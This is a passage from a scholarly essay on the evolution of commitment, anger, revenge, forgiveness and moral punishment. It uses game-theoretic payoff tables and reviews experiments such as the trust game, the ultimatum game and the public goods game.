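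Van Veelen also uses commitment to explain why humans cooperate more than other species. Relatedness and repeated interaction don't seem to explain the difference, since members of hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as members of other primate groups, and many animals deal with each other repeatedly. But humans make a living by planning ahead and working together, which often requires one person to invest before another has delivered. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't favour commitment over exchange, because foresight and language also make it easier to keep track of favours and spread reputations. Commitment may not be uniquely human either. Contributors to Nesse's *Evolution and the Capacity for Commitment* consider whether other animals use commitment when they threaten each other or show that they mean no harm.

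### Commitments that do harm

A disposition spreads in these models because it changes what other people do to the benefit of the person who has it. It need not benefit anyone else. In the trust game, commitment makes both players richer. In the ultimatum game, it only moves money from one to the other, and nothing makes it stop at an equal split:

| Smallest offer the responder will accept | What the proposer offers | What the proposer keeps |
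|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

If proposers always knew what a responder would accept, selection would favour ever greedier responders. Proposers' freedom to go elsewhere could help limit this greed. Although trustors look for committed trustees, proposers would rather deal with responders who settle for less. The account therefore predicts that harsh demands will work best where the other side can't leave.

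Extortionists reject offers much as responders in the laboratory do. A mafia boss, for example, may kill subordinates for handing over too little or wreck businesses that won't pay for protection. A reputation for doing so brings in money, but the destruction reduces the group's total wealth, and the money often flows from poorer people to a richer one. The commitment account predicts this behavior, which is hard to explain with a theory in which people punish to uphold norms that benefit their group.

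Laboratory evidence on the point is ambiguous. In 1996, John Kagel and colleagues ran ultimatum games with chips that were worth three times as much money to one player as to the other. People gave more chips to the player who got less money for them, although doing the reverse would have made the pair richer. That looks self-serving, but people trying to equalise the money would have done the same.

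Threats and promises also differ in when they burden the person who makes them. Fessler and Quintelier point out in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos* that people have to carry out a threat only if it fails to change the other party's behaviour, whereas they have to keep a promise if it succeeds. A temper that always deterred others would therefore never lead to revenge. Studies of acts of revenge look only at cases where deterrence failed and miss the attacks that fear of revenge prevented, which leave no trace.

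Frank begins his book with the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia, which lasted more than 35 years. On New Year's night in 1888, the Hatfields set fire to the McCoys' farmhouse, intending to end the feud by shooting the family as they ran out. They killed a daughter and a son, but the father escaped, and he and his relatives spent the following years killing Hatfields. Either family could have stopped the violence at any time by not avenging the last attack.

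The feud resembles the alternating retaliation of two tit-for-tat players after a mistake, except that each side's commitment to revenge was supposed to prevent the first attack. Once both sides are equally committed, the threat no longer protects either. For vengefulness to have spread because it deterred attacks, it must have prevented more harm, on average, than it caused through feuds like this one. Frank's example can't show that it did. A better test would compare how often people attack those with a reputation for revenge and those without one.

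### Honest people and mimics

An insincere promise works if the other person believes it. A mimic who convinces the trustor keeps 6 euros, while a committed trustee keeps 2. Frank's example is Adolf Hitler, who promised Neville Chamberlain in September 1938 that he would not go to war if Czechoslovakia's borders were redrawn. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had noticed the ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought Hitler would keep his word. If mimics earn more than honest people, one might expect selection to replace honest people with mimics.

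Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* explains why both types survive. Honest people can protect themselves by investigating their partners, but this takes effort, so they don't do it when mimics are rare. The following payoffs illustrate the argument.

| | The partner is honest | The partner is a mimic |
|---|---|---|
| An honest person gets | 4 | 0 |
| A mimic gets | 6 | 2 |

If nobody could tell the types apart, a mimic would always get 2 more than an honest person, and honest people would die out. If everyone could tell them apart at a glance, honest people would deal only with each other and get 4 each. Mimics would be left to deal with each other, get 2 each, and die out.

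Now suppose people meet at random and an honest person can pay 1 to learn who is honest. Those who pay reject mimics and pair up with one another, and the rejected mimics also pair up. An honest person who pays gets 4 − 1 = 3. Without paying, an honest person who deals with whoever comes along gets 4p on average, where p is the proportion of people who are honest. The two payoffs are equal when 4p = 3, which means 75% of people are honest.

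When the share of honest people, p, is below 75%, they do better by investigating. They get 3, while mimics can deal only with each other and get 2, so honesty spreads. When p is above 75%, honest people do better by trusting everyone. Mimics then get 6p + 2(1 − p), or 4p + 2, which is 2 more than honest people get, so mimics spread. The population settles at 75% honest if honest people adjust quickly. If they are slow to notice that mimics have become more common, the share may overshoot and cycle around 75%.

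Some honest people must still be checking at that point, or mimics would keep becoming more common. A mimic's average payoff is 2 plus 4 times the share of the population that is honest and doesn't check. If 75% of people are honest and a share s of them check, a mimic averages 2 + 3(1 − s). This equals the honest payoff of 3 when s is two thirds. Everyone then averages 3, compared with 4 if there were no mimics. The loss comes partly from being cheated and partly from the effort of checking.

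If checking costs k, the share of honest people is 1 − k/4, so it is 90% when k is 0.4 and 60% when k is 1.6. When k is above 2, an honest person who checks gets less than a mimic gets from another mimic, and honest people disappear once they are in the minority. Frank's verbal conclusion that costlier detection means more dishonest people therefore holds only up to a point. The example also assumes that an honest person who checks can always find another honest person. If honest people were rare, searching for one might cost far more than 1.

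The model shows how a trait that makes people pass up gains could survive alongside people who exploit it, but it assumes that a fairly easy and reliable test exists. In *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, the economist Jason Collins (2012) is sceptical of this assumption, because faking an emotion doesn't seem very hard and many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may fail to multiply because people eventually find them out. If so, their reputation stops them, and the visible signs of emotion matter less than Frank thought.

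Fessler and Quintelier doubt that even a long record of good behaviour reveals a person's character. Frank and Hirshleifer had argued that it does, because keeping up a pretence for years is difficult and requires sacrifices. But spies and sleeper agents manage it when the reward is large enough. Someone who has been honest so far can also meet an unexpectedly large temptation, and their earlier honest acts then give them no reason to stay honest. People may be able to trust each other's emotions in small matters but not when the stakes are highest.

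Fessler and Quintelier distinguish subjective commitment, which depends on a person's feelings and values, from objective commitment, in which the person has made it harder to change course. Declarations of love are subjective. An engagement ring that the giver can't get back is partly objective, because buying it leaves less money for courting anyone else. The custom of giving expensive rings suggests that people don't find feelings alone convincing enough, though they might well demand both.

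### Does the theory make sense?

Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel raise a more basic objection than doubts about the signs' reliability. In *Emotions as Strategic Signals* (2004), they argue that Frank's theory relies on a version of an idea from the philosopher David Gauthier. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates with people of the same kind even when defecting would benefit them more, because such people get opportunities that others don't. He concluded that if it is rational to adopt this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Ross and Dumouchel agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that games with constrained maximisers make no consistent mathematical sense.

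In game theory, payoffs are supposed to reflect everything a player cares about. Someone who understands the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates anyway must care about something the payoffs leave out, and is then playing a different game. The same goes for the trustee who has already received 6 euros and returns 4. A selfish trustee who got the money by seeming likely to return 4 has no reason to return them now.

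Frank's 1988 book offers an answer by treating emotions as tastes. In an economist's terms, someone who wants to avoid guilt has a taste for honesty. Suppose that returning less than 4 euros would make the trustee feel as bad as losing 5. Keeping everything is then worth 6 − 5 = 1 to the trustee, while returning 4 is worth 2. The trustee therefore returns 4, the trustor foresees this, and backward induction works as usual, without anyone having to act against their own preferences.

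Guilt has a similar effect on the donation game. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that defecting on a cooperator would make either player feel as bad as losing 2. The payoffs, including guilt, are then as follows.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| The player defects | 1 | 0 |

Cooperating is now the better response to cooperation, and defecting is still the better response to defection. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Here, each player will cooperate if more than 50% confident that the other will.

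Ross and Dumouchel accept that emotions can serve as commitments in assurance games, though not in prisoner's dilemmas. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which payoffs define the game. The players above face a prisoner's dilemma if payoffs are measured in money or offspring, but an assurance game if they are measured in what the players want. Natural selection depends on the first kind of payoff, and people's choices depend on the second. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari built models in which preferences determine behaviour and material success determines which preferences spread.

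Frank made the theory easier to attack by using "rational" and "self-interested" as synonyms. He therefore called an avenger irrational even when the avenger wanted revenge more than anything else. Fessler and Quintelier make the related complaint that describing emotions as commitment devices splits a person into a strategist and someone whose feelings the strategist exploits. That would be a problem if people chose their emotions in order to influence others, but emotions can evolve without anyone choosing them.

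Ross and Dumouchel propose a larger revision, in which emotions are social signals rather than inner states. People use these signals to settle which game they are playing, and the signals' meaning depends on conventions that evolved culturally. An indignant reply to an offer, for instance, might make clear that both sides should treat the deal as a matter of fairness. This could explain how people with the payoffs in the last table come to cooperate when they might both have defected. The view has more trouble explaining private emotion. A receptionist who secretly keeps a wallet and feels guilty sends no signal to anyone. Frank's theory can explain this guilt, because guilt would not bind people if they felt it only when someone was watching.

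Treating emotions as preferences thus removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't solve the problem of mimics. A person who seems to feel guilt but feels none still gets 3 from a cooperator in the donation game, where an honest player gets 2. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, calls the belief that people can reliably see each other's dispositions the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and attributes it to both Frank and Gauthier. His evidence is that any newspaper contains many stories of successful deceit. But Frank expects a good deal of successful deceit, and newspapers rarely report that someone kept a promise. Frank's view depends on whether people judge each other's dispositions correctly often enough for the stakes involved.

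Binmore also warns that a suitable preference can be invented to fit any consistent behaviour. If a trustee returns 4 euros, saying that avoiding guilt must have been worth at least 4 euros to that person explains little. The preference has to predict what people will do in other situations. The commitment account has an advantage here because it specifies that the preferences that evolved should be those that would influence other people's choices if those people knew about them. A threat can influence only someone who has a choice, so the account predicts that responders will be more tolerant of a low offer when the proposer could not have made a better one.

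Experiments support this prediction. Sally Blount reported in 1995 that responders rejected fewer low offers when a computer had generated them. In 2003 Armin Falk and colleagues found that people rejected an unequal split less often when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. Dislike of getting less than someone else would not by itself produce either result, since the sums were the same. The results fit the commitment view well, but they also fit the deterrence account, which predicts a stronger response to deliberate harm too.

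## The view that anger and revenge deter, and forgiveness repairs

In the commitment account, a fierce temper is useful because it deters people from offending in the first place, and acting on it after an offence brings only losses. McCullough and colleagues argue that revenge itself is useful, because someone who has just gained by harming another person may well do it again, and revenge lowers what the offender expects to gain next time. It may also discourage others who hear about it.

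Retaliation deters future offences only if people learn from it how the victim is likely to respond. Suppose Ann gains 2 by doing something that makes Bob lose 1, and Bob retaliates by making her lose 3. She ends up worse off than if she had left him alone, but this protects Bob from further harm only if she connects her loss with what she did and expects him to react the same way again. Onlookers have to infer more, because they must judge from Bob's quarrel with Ann how he would respond to a different offence by someone else.

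If revenge evolved to teach this lesson, people should be more vengeful when others are watching and when nobody else will protect them. McCullough and colleagues cite experiments in which victims retaliated more if an audience had seen the provocation, especially if the audience let them know they looked weak. In a 1982 study by Richard Felson, arguments between two men in the street were twice as likely to turn violent when a third person was present. But some experiments have found no effect of an audience. In St. Louis, Missouri, retaliatory homicide was most common in the districts with the most poverty and unemployment, and negligible in the least disadvantaged ones. This may be because people in poor districts don't trust the police to settle disputes, or because those districts have more violence of every kind.

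There is also some evidence that retaliation deters bad treatment. Linda Molm analysed five laboratory studies in which pairs of people made 250 consecutive choices to reward each other, punish each other or withhold a reward. Pairs who punished in response to bad treatment rewarded each other more often, while pairs who punished indiscriminately rewarded each other less often. These are correlations, so they don't show that punishment caused the better treatment. In a 1977 experiment by Diamond, male students wrote an essay and received insulting criticism of it. A day later they could give the critic ten electric shocks, which were actually fake. Those who expected to swap places with the critic afterwards chose weaker shocks. The threat of retaliation restrained people who were themselves taking revenge, so it can discourage victims from responding to an offence as well as discourage the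 offence itself.

### Revenge, avoidance or forgiveness

McCullough and colleagues propose that people choose between revenge and forgiveness by estimating the risk that the offender will exploit them again and the future value of the relationship. To see how these could interact, suppose Bob expects Ann to bring him future benefits worth G and, unless something changes, to do him further harm worth M. Retaliating reduces his payoff by 1. It has a one in two chance of stopping the harm, a one in four chance of changing nothing, and a one in four chance of leading Ann to end the relationship, which would leave Bob with neither the benefits nor the harm.

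If Bob carries on without retaliating, he can expect G − M. If he retaliates, he can expect ½G + ¼(G − M) − 1, or ¾G − ¼M − 1. If he avoids Ann from now on, he gets 0. When M is 4, the results are as follows.

| Future benefits from Ann (G) | Carry on without retaliating | Retaliate | Avoid her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 0 |

Bob does best to avoid Ann if her future benefits are worth less than about 2.7, to retaliate if they are worth between about 2.7 and 8, and to let the matter drop if they are worth more. If he can't avoid her, perhaps because they live in the same village, he should retaliate whenever her future benefits are worth less than 8. If Ann apologises and convinces him to expect a harm of only 2, revenge is never his best choice. He should then avoid her if her future benefits are worth less than 2, and otherwise let the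 matter drop.

The example also shows why the account is hard to test. Greater relationship value favours forgiveness over revenge, but it can also favour revenge over avoidance. McCullough and colleagues accept that a long future together may make some revenge worthwhile, because there are more offences to prevent. Researchers therefore need to measure both estimates and know which other responses were open to the victim.

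Pat Barclay adds, in a commentary on their paper, that people have to guess at all these quantities, so even a well-designed system would sometimes produce far too much revenge or forgiveness. People tend not to see excessive forgiveness as a mistake because they admire it.

In this account, a forgiving victim makes clear that the offence did harm, but also that good relations can resume if the offender doesn't repeat it. Failing to retaliate is not enough, so a weak subordinate who puts up with a bully has not forgiven the bully. Forgiveness is a way of lowering M without the drawbacks of revenge.

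### How much weight one person gives another

The welfare tradeoff ratio makes "good treatment" more precise. It is the weight one person gives another's welfare relative to their own when the two conflict. If Ann's ratio towards Bob is 1/2, she gives a loss of 2 to him the same weight as a gain of 1 to herself. She would take a gain of 10 if Bob lost 15, which she counts as 7.5, but not if he lost 25, which she counts as 12.5. With a ratio of zero she would ignore his losses, and with a negative ratio she would accept a loss herself to hurt him.

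Bob can't see this number, but he can infer a limit on it from what Ann does. If she knowingly makes him lose 40 so that she can gain 10, her ratio is at most 10/40, or 1/4. Bob will be angry if he thinks he is entitled to 1/2. If she had gained 30, her ratio could be as high as 3/4, and he would have no reason to think that she valued him less than he expected. In *The grammar of anger*, Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017) derive their main predictions from this reasoning. They mention that the ratio may vary with the stakes. Someone might weigh a friend's interests as heavily as their own over a parking space but not over a promotion.

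McCullough and colleagues distinguish two forms of the ratio. The monitored ratio reflects how the other person might reward or punish the act if they found out. The intrinsic ratio is the weight the actor gives the other person's welfare even when that person can't find out, because it matters to the actor anyway, as a child's welfare does to a parent. An employee might give a feared colleague's interests a weight of 1/2 in the colleague's presence and 1/10 behind their back. To separate the two ratios, researchers have to vary whether the other person can find out.

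On this view, revenge raises the offender's monitored ratio. It makes the offender more cautious but doesn't make them care more about the victim, so it gives little protection against offences the victim is unlikely to discover. Forgiveness is meant to raise the intrinsic ratio, for instance by reminding the offender of what the victim has done for them. This would be better if it worked, but an offender who goes unpunished might also conclude that offending has no consequences.

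### Anger as bargaining

Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides developed a closely related theory in 2009, called the recalibrational theory of anger. It holds that anger evolved to make other people give more weight to the angry person's welfare. An angry person can do this by threatening to inflict harm or withdraw benefits. The theory explains why most anger leads to argument instead of violence, and why a sincere apology can end it even without compensation. The angry person wants the offender to behave differently in future, and the apology is evidence that they will.

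People who can do more harm or provide more benefits have more bargaining power, so the theory predicts that they will expect better treatment and get angry more easily. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* summarises a test of this among American college students. Men with more upper-body strength were more prone to anger, felt entitled to more, had been in more fights and reported more success in conflicts. Among women, physical attractiveness, but not strength, predicted all of these except fighting. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, people with greater upper-body strength also had a reputation for being angrier.

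Other researchers have failed to find the pattern. In *Physical Condition as a Predictor of Personality*, a University of Edinburgh study, none of the body measurements correlated with verbal or physical aggression in either sex, and most of the predictions about attractive women also failed. A simple version of the theory also has trouble explaining average differences between the sexes. According to McCullough and colleagues, 99.9% of women have less upper-body strength than the average man. Women are much less vengeful than men and less physically aggressive, but no less prone to anger. The theory can explain this if women's bargaining power comes from other sources, such as allies, but testing that explanation requires a measure of those sources that doesn't depend on how angry people get.

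Even a reliable link between strength and anger would not show that natural selection produced it. Strong boys may learn that anger gets them what they want, while weak boys learn that it gets them hurt. McCullough and colleagues suggest a way to test whether men inherit vengefulness itself or a physique that encourages it. Genes seem to account for 30–40% of the variation in self-reported vengefulness. If they act mainly by making some men stronger, this figure should fall substantially when researchers compare men of equal strength.

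Sell and colleagues (2017) ran 23 experiments on what makes people angry, with participants in the United States, Australia, Romania, India and Turkey, and among the Shuar, who hunt and farm in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one scenario, participants imagined that a classmate pushed in front of them at a pay phone, which made them miss their bus. They rated their anger, then learned that the classmate had called to save a winning lottery ticket. For Americans, the ticket was worth either $1,000 or $5. Participants were less angry when the ticket was worth more, even though they missed the same bus in both versions.

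A second scenario varied whether the offender had chosen the victim. During a class trip, a prankster put a slug or a cockroach in the participant's lunch, along with an insulting message. Participants were much angrier if he had known whose lunch it was. If he hadn't known, the prank revealed little about how he valued them in particular.

In *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, Righi and Silva Júnior (2025) repeated these experiments with 225 Brazilians and found the same effects. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

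| Country | Less anger when the offender gained more | More anger when the offender chose the victim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Australia | 0.82 | 1.9 |
| Romania | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| India | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Turkey | 0.52 | 1.5 |
| Brazil | 0.55 | 1.37 |

The Shuar heard different stories because they had little use for pay phones. Women imagined that a visitor had borrowed their cooking pot without asking, to brew a drink either for her husband or for the president of the Shuar Federation. They were less angry when the drink was for the president, with an effect of 0.98. Men imagined that a visitor had taken their chainsaw, either to cut firewood or to clear a tree that was blocking his truck's way home. Their anger didn't differ significantly between the versions. Sell and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the value of firewood to people who cook with it, but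 they didn't follow this up with the participants.

In further experiments, participants chose what to say to someone they had angered, or rated how such statements would affect their own anger. For example, Shuar participants imagined that their untied dog had killed a neighbour's chickens. They preferred to say that they had untied it because there was a jaguar near the house, rather than because they needed the rope for a hammock. In every population, offenders preferred to say that the harm was small and their need was great, and victims said that such statements would calm them.

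The most important finding is that victims are less angry when the offender gains more, because it contradicts another plausible theory, that anger is a reaction to inequality. If a victim loses 5, the difference between the two people changes by 10 when the offender gains 5, but only by 7 when the offender gains 2, so that theory predicts more anger in the first case. Victims are also angrier when the offender chose them specifically than when the offender struck at random, which is hard to explain as the enforcement of a social norm. Sell and colleagues cite evidence that outsiders react the opposite way and consider offenders who strike at random more deserving of punishment.

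These results are limited because most participants were students imagining minor incidents. A large gain may also calm people because it makes an act look like an emergency. In Brazil, anger fell by only 0.04 on a scale from −3 to 3 when people learned that the ticket was worth little, but by 0.86 when it was worth a lot. People may therefore start by assuming that someone who pushes in has no good reason, then accept a good excuse when they hear one. That is compatible with the theory, but people could also have learned to reason this way.

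### Anger and hatred

Some revenge doesn't seem to be aimed at getting better treatment. A dead offender can't learn to value the avenger more, although killing may frighten others. Mitchell Landers, Aaron Sell and two colleagues argue in *The evolutionary logic of anger and hatred* that people hate those whose existence or success harms them, and that the function of hatred is to motivate people to get rid of such enemies or make them less dangerous.

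Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research shows that hatred is not just intense anger*, describes their test with 368 Americans and 357 Britons. Some participants thought of a person they were very angry at but did not hate, and others thought of the person they hated most in the world. All rated 16 possible goals and responses. Angry people wanted to confront the person, explain themselves and get an apology. Those thinking of someone they hated were more likely to want to avoid the person for life or harm them, and didn't think an apology would help. The more intense their hatred, the less they wanted to talk.

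The instructions probably exaggerated the difference, because they told people in the first group to leave out anyone they hated. The two groups also thought of different people, so their responses may partly reflect what those people had done. Very intense anger went with some of the same harmful wishes as hatred, so anger may turn into hatred when bargaining fails. The distinction still matters for the deterrence account, because if hatred motivates much of the most violent revenge, showing that anger is a form of bargaining doesn't explain that violence.

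### Do people forgive as the account predicts?

Researchers have tested both estimates that McCullough and colleagues propose. People forgive more readily when an offence was unintentional or unavoidable, and when the offender shows remorse or offers to make amends. Admitting guilt without remorse or an offer of amends can make forgiveness less likely. This pattern makes sense if victims are judging the risk of another offence, since a bare admission confirms that the offender meant to do it and gives no reason to expect better behaviour.

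In a 2010 study, McCullough's group followed people for 100 days after someone had harmed them. Those who valued the relationship more forgave faster, even after the researchers allowed for how painful and deliberate the offence was, how close the victim felt to the offender, and whether the offender had apologised. But the measure of relationship value included the statement "I thought about the things I still like about our relationship." Someone who agrees with this may already have begun to forgive, so the study doesn't clearly show which came first.

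Experiments help with this problem. Johan Karremans and Henk Aarts found in 2007 that people who had just seen the name of someone close to them were more inclined to forgive imaginary offences, and deliberated less about it. In 2012, Jeni Burnette and colleagues used a similar method to study relationship value and exploitation risk together, and Benjamin Tabak and colleagues studied forgiveness in an economic game. Both studies broadly supported the model.

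These studies show when victims forgive, but they provide less evidence on whether forgiveness repairs relationships in the way the account requires. To test this, researchers would have to follow offenders and check whether those who were forgiven treated their victims better afterwards, including when the victims could not find out. If they improved only when their victims could find out, that would suggest that forgiveness had raised only the monitored ratio.

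### Punishment that the offender never discovers

A punishment can't teach offenders anything if they never find out about it. Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr used this fact in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014) to separate deterrence from retribution, the wish to make offenders suffer for what they did. Participants in their experiments could pay to punish someone who had behaved unfairly, and sometimes knew that the person would never find out. Both victims and uninvolved observers often paid for this hidden punishment.

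People were also poor judges of their own motives. Those who said they wanted to deter unfairness did tend to punish in ways that could deter it, but those who said they wanted retribution were no more likely than others to use hidden punishment.

These results refute the idea that deterrence is the conscious aim of punishment, but they count less strongly against deterrence as its evolutionary function. In the past, an offender who lost food or a weapon as punishment would usually have noticed, and could often have guessed who was responsible. A simple desire to hurt offenders would therefore have deterred people often enough, even if those who felt it never thought about the future. McCullough and colleagues make a similar argument about drivers who retaliate against strangers. Even so, a mechanism that evolved specifically to deter should make people prefer punishment that the offender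 knows about. Researchers could measure this preference by asking people how much they would pay to have the offender told.

The commitment account explains hidden punishment more easily, because a desire for revenge that ignores consequences makes a better threat. Or people may want something from punishment besides deterrence. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) describes four experiments with 600 Americans and 74 Mentawai, Indonesian farmers who have no central political authority. The experiments tested the idea that punishment restores a mutually beneficial relationship by compensating the victim and imposing an extra penalty on the offender. Participants wanted victims to receive more of whatever they had lost. They also demanded harsher punishment when the victim had lost more, even if the offender had gained no more.

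A pure deterrent would not depend on the victim's loss in this way. Suppose a thief gains 10 by killing a neighbour's pig and has a one in two chance of being caught. A fine has to exceed 20 to make the theft unprofitable, whether the owner values the pig at 10 or at 30. Compensation, by contrast, has to be three times as high in the second case. But participants also wanted penalties beyond compensation, and higher ones for repeat offenders and deliberate offences, as one would expect if they were also trying to prevent further harm.

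The recalibrational theory can explain part of this without compensation. A thief who gains 10 when the owner loses 10 might have a welfare tradeoff ratio as high as 1, but one who knowingly makes the owner lose 30 for the same gain has a ratio of at most 1/3, and should therefore provoke more anger. But the theory doesn't predict that people would want the victim repaid in kind. Compensation seems to be a separate goal, which many small-scale societies have institutionalized.

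However, compensation doesn't explain Crockett and colleagues' results, because their participants paid to make the offender worse off without restoring what the victim had lost. The Mentawai experiments show that people combine several goals when they decide what an offender deserves, but this doesn't explain why people would want to harm an offender in secret.

### Does revenge need its own adaptation?

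In another commentary on McCullough and colleagues, Filippo Aureli and Colleen Schaffner object that the proposed system is more complicated than necessary. Macaques retaliate too, and sometimes attack an aggressor's relatives. Aureli and Schaffner doubt that either monkeys or people usually calculate the future value of a relationship. They think a victim's general feeling about a partner, formed by their past dealings, could determine whether the victim retaliates or makes peace.

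This objection is mainly about how revenge works. Aureli and Schaffner agree that retaliation harms aggressors, and they call this its key function in macaques. A feeling that reflects how a partner has behaved could supply both estimates in the deterrence account, at least roughly. Those estimates would be wrong when the future suddenly differs from the past, for example when an old friend is about to move abroad. If victims adjust to such news at once, they must be using more than a feeling built up from experience.

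A more serious challenge is that people may need no special mechanism for revenge. A child who hits back and finds that the bullying stops learns that retaliation works, and an adult can foresee the same result without trying it. Such learning or foresight could produce the link between strength and anger, or the higher rate of revenge where police are weak. Similar results in different cultures don't rule this out, because people everywhere deal with others who might exploit them and could learn similar lessons.

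The challenge is weaker if it relies on foresight alone. Someone who retaliates only to influence the future has no reason to punish at a loss to themselves when nobody will notice. Daniel Balliet and Tila Pronk, also commenting on McCullough and colleagues, describe further evidence from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People with more self-control were less inclined to avenge a partner's defection, but only if they cared relatively little about other people's payoffs. For these people, thinking ahead seems to have restrained revenge. Among people who cared more about others, however, self-control and time to think sometimes led to more revenge, so foresight may either restrain revenge or encourage it.

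Learning is harder to rule out, since people might keep retaliating out of habit even when it can't help them. Such a habit should weaken if retaliation repeatedly fails, and should be strongest in people whose retaliation has worked before. An evolved desire for revenge might also respond to experience, but it should appear even in people who have never benefited from retaliating. Researchers would therefore learn more from studying young children, or adults facing an unfamiliar kind of offence, than from another survey of adults' reactions to queue-jumping.

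The philosopher Isaac Wiegman argues in *Payback without Bookkeeping* (2019) that retaliation could instead have begun in wars of attrition, contests in which both sides keep incurring losses until one gives up and the other wins. Suppose two animals are fighting over food, each loses 1 unit a minute, and each will give up once it has lost 10. If one fights back hard enough to double the other's losses, its rival leaves after five minutes. The winner gets the food immediately, so retaliation can benefit it even if neither animal remembers the fight and they never meet again.

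This explanation requires much less of the animals than deterrence does, because the rival only has to find the fight not worth continuing and doesn't have to learn anything about its opponent's character. It fits immediate retaliation in a fight over something both sides still want. It doesn't explain revenge taken years later as well, because the contest is over by then and avengers can benefit only from how people treat them afterwards.

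## The view that moral anger serves the group, and the punishment experiments

The deterrence account best explains anger when the angry person is the victim and stands to gain from better treatment. It explains anger on behalf of a large group less well, because people get angry with shirkers even when they have little to gain from confronting them. If one of thirty villagers shirks the work of clearing an irrigation ditch, each of the others loses very little. Whoever confronts the shirker risks a quarrel, while the other 28 share the benefit without the risk.

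According to the theory of strong reciprocity, people punish cheats out of moral anger because this anger helped groups to cooperate. Its main proponents are the economists Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Ernst Fehr, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution. Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, quote Gintis's claim that humans are "predisposed to cooperate with others and punish non-cooperators", even when self-interest, kinship and reciprocal altruism cannot justify it. Anger motivates the punishment, and shame makes it effective, because cheats who feel ashamed are more likely to reform than to hit back or to accept the penalty and keep cheating.

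According to the accounts based on exchange, commitment and deterrence, individuals gain on average from their anger. But a strong reciprocator who punishes ends up worse off than a neighbour who doesn't, so the theory of strong reciprocity has to explain why such people didn't die out.

### Who does the punishing?

The problem is easiest to see in the public goods game that most experimenters use. Four players start with 20 units each. Their contributions are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to every player. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* calculates that everyone gets 32 units if all four contribute everything. If one contributes nothing and the others still contribute everything, the free rider gets 44 and the others get 24.

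Suppose players can now punish each other, and each unit they spend takes 3 from the target. If two of the three contributors spend 3 each to punish the free rider, the free rider is left with 44 − 18 = 26, less than the 32 they would have had by contributing. The two punishers have 21 each, but the third contributor, who didn't punish, still has 24. The second-order problem is that if people imitate whoever does best, contributors who don't punish will replace those who do, and then nothing will restrain the free riders.

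Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson proposed in 2003 that competition between groups could solve the problem that punishers do worse than contributors who never punish. Their argument depends on punishment costing much less than contributing when cheating is rare. A player who contributes 20 gets back only 8 of it, so contributing costs 12 in every round. Punishing costs something only when somebody cheats. If that happens in one round in fifty and the punisher then spends 3, he loses an average of 0.06 a round compared with a contributor who never punishes. Competition between groups therefore has a much smaller disadvantage to overcome for punishing than for contributing. In their simulations, groups with more cooperators tended to defeat and replace other groups, and punishment allowed cooperation to survive in much larger groups than it could otherwise.

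They mainly meant cultural rather than genetic selection. Migration and intermarriage soon make neighbouring groups genetically similar, but groups can keep different customs if newcomers adopt local ones. *The nature of human altruism* (2003) argues that purely genetic theories can't explain important patterns of human altruism, and points to cultural evolution and the joint evolution of genes and culture. Shame could have evolved through this joint evolution. Once a group customarily punishes shirkers, people who are quick to feel shame avoid punishment, and genes for that tendency can spread because they benefit the individual.

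This is a better explanation of how punishment persists than of how it began. A lone punisher among free riders has someone to punish in every round, so it loses a lot, and there are no other punishers to share the loss.

Groups could also punish those who fail to punish. In the example above, the third contributor would have joined in if staying out had cost more than 3. Someone then has to punish those who don't punish the non-punishers, and so on, though each further step matters less because it is needed less often. A bigger difficulty, shown by Boyd and Richerson in 1992, is that such a system can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms the group. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes an experiment in which contributions did the group no good. Participants contributed 5.6 units a round when they could punish each other and 1.6 when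 they couldn't. In another version of the game, the figures were 3.4 and 0.7. Competition between groups would therefore have to favour useful norms as well as a readiness to enforce them.

In 2010 Boyd, Gintis and Bowles suggested that people coordinate punishment. They signal that they are willing to punish, and go ahead only if enough others signal too, so someone who is willing alone loses only the small cost of the signal. Suppose two people have to spend 3 each to make a free rider contribute fully for the next five rounds, and each member of the group then gains 8 a round, or 40 in all. If exactly two people are willing, both gain more than they spend, and neither would benefit from dropping out. A third member gains even more by staying out, but couldn't replace both of them. Coordination makes punishment much easier to explain, but partly by making it profitable, and people who punish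 for profit are not strong reciprocators in Gintis's sense.

### Fehr and Gächter's experiment

Fehr and Gächter, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, compared groups that kept the same members with groups whose members changed every round. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the final round. With punishment, contributions ranged from about 50% to 95% of what participants had.

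Their better-known experiment of 2002 was designed so that punishers could not gain anything by punishing. In groups of four, 240 students played the game described above for six rounds with punishment and six without. The groups changed after every round so that nobody met the same person twice under the same rules, and players knew nothing about their partners' identities or earlier choices. After seeing what the others had contributed, each player could spend up to 10 units on punishing each of them, and every unit spent took 3 from the target. If a punished free rider then contributed more, only people in later groups benefited.

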